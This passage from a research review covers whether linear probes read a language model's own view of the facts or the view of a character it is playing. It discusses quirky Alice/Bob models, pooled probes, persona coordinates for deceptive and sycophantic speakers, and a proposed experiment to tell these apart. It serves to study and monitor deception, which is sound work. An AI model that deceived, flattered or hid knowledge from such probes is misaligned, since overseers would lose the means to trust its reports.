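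For a true statement in one of Alice's prompts, all three are +1 and the score is a + b + c. If Bob is speaking and would reject the statement, S becomes −1 and the score is a + b − c. The transfer results suggest that a + b is usually larger than c, so these probes don't mainly follow the speaker. But the results can't separate a from b, because the experiment includes no question that Alice gets wrong and the network gets right.

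In the reverse experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's. These probes didn't switch to the model's output either, which makes it less likely that the procedure itself favours the network's view. The researchers conclude that both characters' knowledge stays readable whoever is speaking. If so, the labels determine whose answers a probe tracks, and a developer who mistakenly trusted Bob could end up with a stable probe for Bob's answers.

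Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered an alternative, the "Chameleon" hypothesis, in which the network always represents the truth, or the view of some typical speaker, and adjusts it at the end to suit whoever is speaking. Bob's answers would then have no lasting representation in Alice's prompts. The reverse experiment seems to count against this, although a network trained so heavily on Bob may keep his answers available when an ordinary network wouldn't. The researchers think it implausible that a base model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts.

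#### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Mallen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activations along a probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average and w is the probe's direction. The term in brackets is how far h lies from the average along that direction. Activations 3 units above the average end up 3 units below it, and nothing else changes.

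Reversing the difference-in-means direction affected the model's answers much more than reversing the directions found by logistic regression. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where difference in means carried over best from Alice to Bob. This could mean that the model makes little use of the feature there, or that later layers can't correctly process activations that didn't occur in training. The researchers also measured how well the model's output still matched Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which doesn't show whether one representation of the facts supports both characters. They leave that test, changing Alice's representation while Bob is answering, to future work.

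#### Noticing that the speaker has changed

A probe that can't identify the model's view may still help show when the output has become unreliable. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe's readings from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the readings on new questions were. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5, and it needed no examples of Bob's answers.

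The names in the prompts probably don't fully explain how the method detected the change. With logistic regression, detection scores were between 0.78 and 0.85 on the three sets where the model behaved much the same for both characters, and at least 0.94 on the others. If the method had relied only on the name "Bob", it should have scored about equally well on all the sets.

### Easy questions and pooled probes

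Real models aren't trained to err whenever they read "Bob", so a method also has to work when the distraction comes from the data. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the political statements, comments on news sites, and the maths problems that include a professor's opinion. They proposed two ways to improve existing probes.

One method was to add easy questions with labels. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger can't learn to track a professor's opinion, because no professor appears in its training data. The researchers tried such a probe on its own. They also trained a probe on a weighted sum of CCS's loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped that CCS would find features that matter for the hard task and that the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth.

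The other idea was to pool 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in case at least one of them tracked the truth. In one version, the researchers added the probes one at a time and reversed any that didn't agree with the pool on more than half of the questions. In another, they weighted each probe by its score on the easy questions, in proportion to e^((score − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe that scored 0.9 would count about 55 times as much as one that scored 0.5.

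Neither idea worked reliably. Pools of principal components were the only methods that had not followed political leaning, but they failed on the news comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexually explicit content. Only a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own worked examples avoided this.

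The researchers also tried scaling all the probes in a pool to the same variance when the professor was present, so that a few could not dominate the total. This made performance worse, possibly because it gave more weight to components that carry mostly noise.

Labels on easy questions helped most in a computer security test that involved telling malicious sequences of commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no other method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version. Mallen and colleagues also found that their probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. Both results suggest that labels on easy questions may become more useful as models improve, though the largest model in either study dates from 2024.

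Labels for easy questions still can't show whether a probe has found the model's view or a character's, because both would agree on something like which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody can check the answers to hard questions, a method that has found the wrong feature may fail without anyone noticing.

### Coordinates for the speaker

Another approach is to look for the features that represent the speaker. Mahadik and Skapars did this in 2026 with Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, and repeated the main comparisons on Llama 3-8B. They built on *The Assistant Axis*, which found that training steers chatbots towards one region of a space of personas but ties them to it only loosely.

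Mahadik and Skapars asked the 3B model ten questions about whether to disclose inconvenient information. The model answered each question as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and as the default assistant. They averaged the activations over the words of each reply and then over each character's replies, which gave one vector per character. After subtracting the average over all the characters, they found the principal components of the vectors and used the first three as coordinates.

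The first coordinate cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones and placed the default assistant close to the honest group. A second set of characters, including a flatterer and a blunt adviser, gave coordinates for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The researchers also tested the coordinates on ten other datasets, five about deception and five about sycophancy. They trained two probes on one dataset, one using all the activations and the other using only the three coordinates, and tested both on the rest. The three-coordinate probe did better for most pairs of datasets. Its largest gains came where the other probe had transferred poorly, and some scores that were already high fell. The paper plots the gains but gives no overall figure in its text. Some test sets have as few as 22 examples, so individual comparisons could easily be due to chance.

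These probes detect how a model is speaking, such as whether it is hiding something, not whether a statement is true. They could still help interpret a truth probe. If a truth probe's readings depended heavily on the speaker's coordinates in persona space, the probe would probably be tracking the speaker. An experimenter could also hold the activations at a fixed point in that space while the conversation changes. *The Assistant Axis* did something similar to keep a model's behaviour stable, but neither study used its coordinates to check a truth probe.

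Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ask the closely related question of whether each persona has its own machinery for preferences or shares some of it with others. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a direction that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted between prompts and situations, and they also steered Gemma along it. A preference direction should change its reading when a new persona wants something different, whereas a direction for the model's own view of the facts should keep the same reading. The role-play studies tested for that stability, with mixed results.

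*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using an external probe. This may give better access to the network's information, but the second persona could also form its own opinions. One way to check would be to test it on the quirky models, where the second persona should be able to report both the correct answer and Bob's.

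### What a decisive test would need

Bob's rule for hemispheres is a good starting point because it has little to do with the right answer. An experimenter could add Carol, who thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its name begins with a letter from A to M, and leave out Alice so that no character is always right.

| City | In the northern hemisphere? | Bob's answer | Carol's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
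| Cairo | yes | yes | yes |
| Tokyo | yes | yes | no |
| Chicago | yes | no | yes |
| Toronto | yes | no | no |
| Jakarta | no | yes | yes |
| Sydney | no | yes | no |
| Lima | no | no | yes |
| Santiago | no | no | no |

With 100 cities of each kind, Bob and Carol would each be right half the time and would agree with each other half the time. A probe that read the hemisphere would match the correct answers on all 800 cities and each character on 400. The set should also include some towns that the model reliably places in the wrong hemisphere, because a probe for the model's view should repeat those mistakes.

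The experimenter would teach the model both characters' rules but keep Carol out of the probe's training data. If the probe had learned to ignore only Bob's opinion, it could still report Carol's.

#### Questions that the characters cannot answer

The model also needs to know some things that the characters don't. For example, the experimenter could ask whether penicillin comes from a mould while the model is playing Darwin. Darwin died decades before penicillin was discovered, so Burns's confidence test should distinguish Darwin's opinion from the model's view, and in this case the experimenter can check the answer.

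A modern doctor would know about penicillin, so the probe might be reading what a doctor would say. To rule that out, the experimenter could train the model on invented facts, such as the opening hours of a museum that doesn't exist, and then introduce characters who have never heard of the museum. But the model could still imagine a speaker who knows everything it knows, and questions alone can't separate that speaker's view from the model's own.

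#### Changing the feature

Testing how the network uses the feature could separate the model's view from the character's. Suppose that in a story, Bob travels to Sydney in July and packs for summer because his rule places Sydney in the northern hemisphere. A model that represents Sydney's location correctly should predict that he arrives in winter. The experimenter would reverse the candidate feature, changing its reading for Sydney from southern to northern, and see what else changed.

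| What the model writes | The feature is the network's shared estimate | The feature is what a geographer would say | The feature is the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geographer's answer about Sydney | changes | changes | changes |
| The answer of a liar who knows geography | changes | stays the same | changes |
| Bob's answer | stays the same | stays the same | changes |
| The weather Bob finds in July | changes | stays the same | stays the same |

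Reversing a truth feature shouldn't affect a character's answers if they have nothing to do with the truth. Bob's answer depends on longitude, so it should stay the same. The test therefore needs the story as well as the yes-or-no questions, because the weather in the story depends on where Sydney is, whatever Bob believes.

The predictions assume that the network computes the liar's answer from the shared estimate and not from an imagined geographer, and that reversing the feature doesn't damage the rest of the computation. Mallen and colleagues found that changes to early layers made the model's answers random, so the experimenter should reverse an unrelated direction by the same amount and check that the story still makes sense.

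Each of the experiments above meets part of this design.

| Requirement | Quirky models | Professor's opinion | Persona coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters whose answers are independent of the truth | Partly: Bob follows rules, but Alice is always right | Yes: the professor's answers are random | No |
| A character absent from the probe's training | Yes: Bob | Only for probes trained on easy questions alone | No: only new datasets |
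| Questions the model can answer and the characters can't | No | No | No |
| Changing the feature and comparing behaviour across characters | Partly: only Bob's answers | No | No |

Even Bob's rules aren't always independent of the truth. In the addition problems, he rejects every correct sum, so his answers carry information about which sums are right. The hemisphere questions avoid this if the experimenter balances the cities. The quirky models would probably need the fewest changes, because Mallen and colleagues have released their models, data and code. An experimenter would have to add Carol, remove Alice, and write the stories about July.
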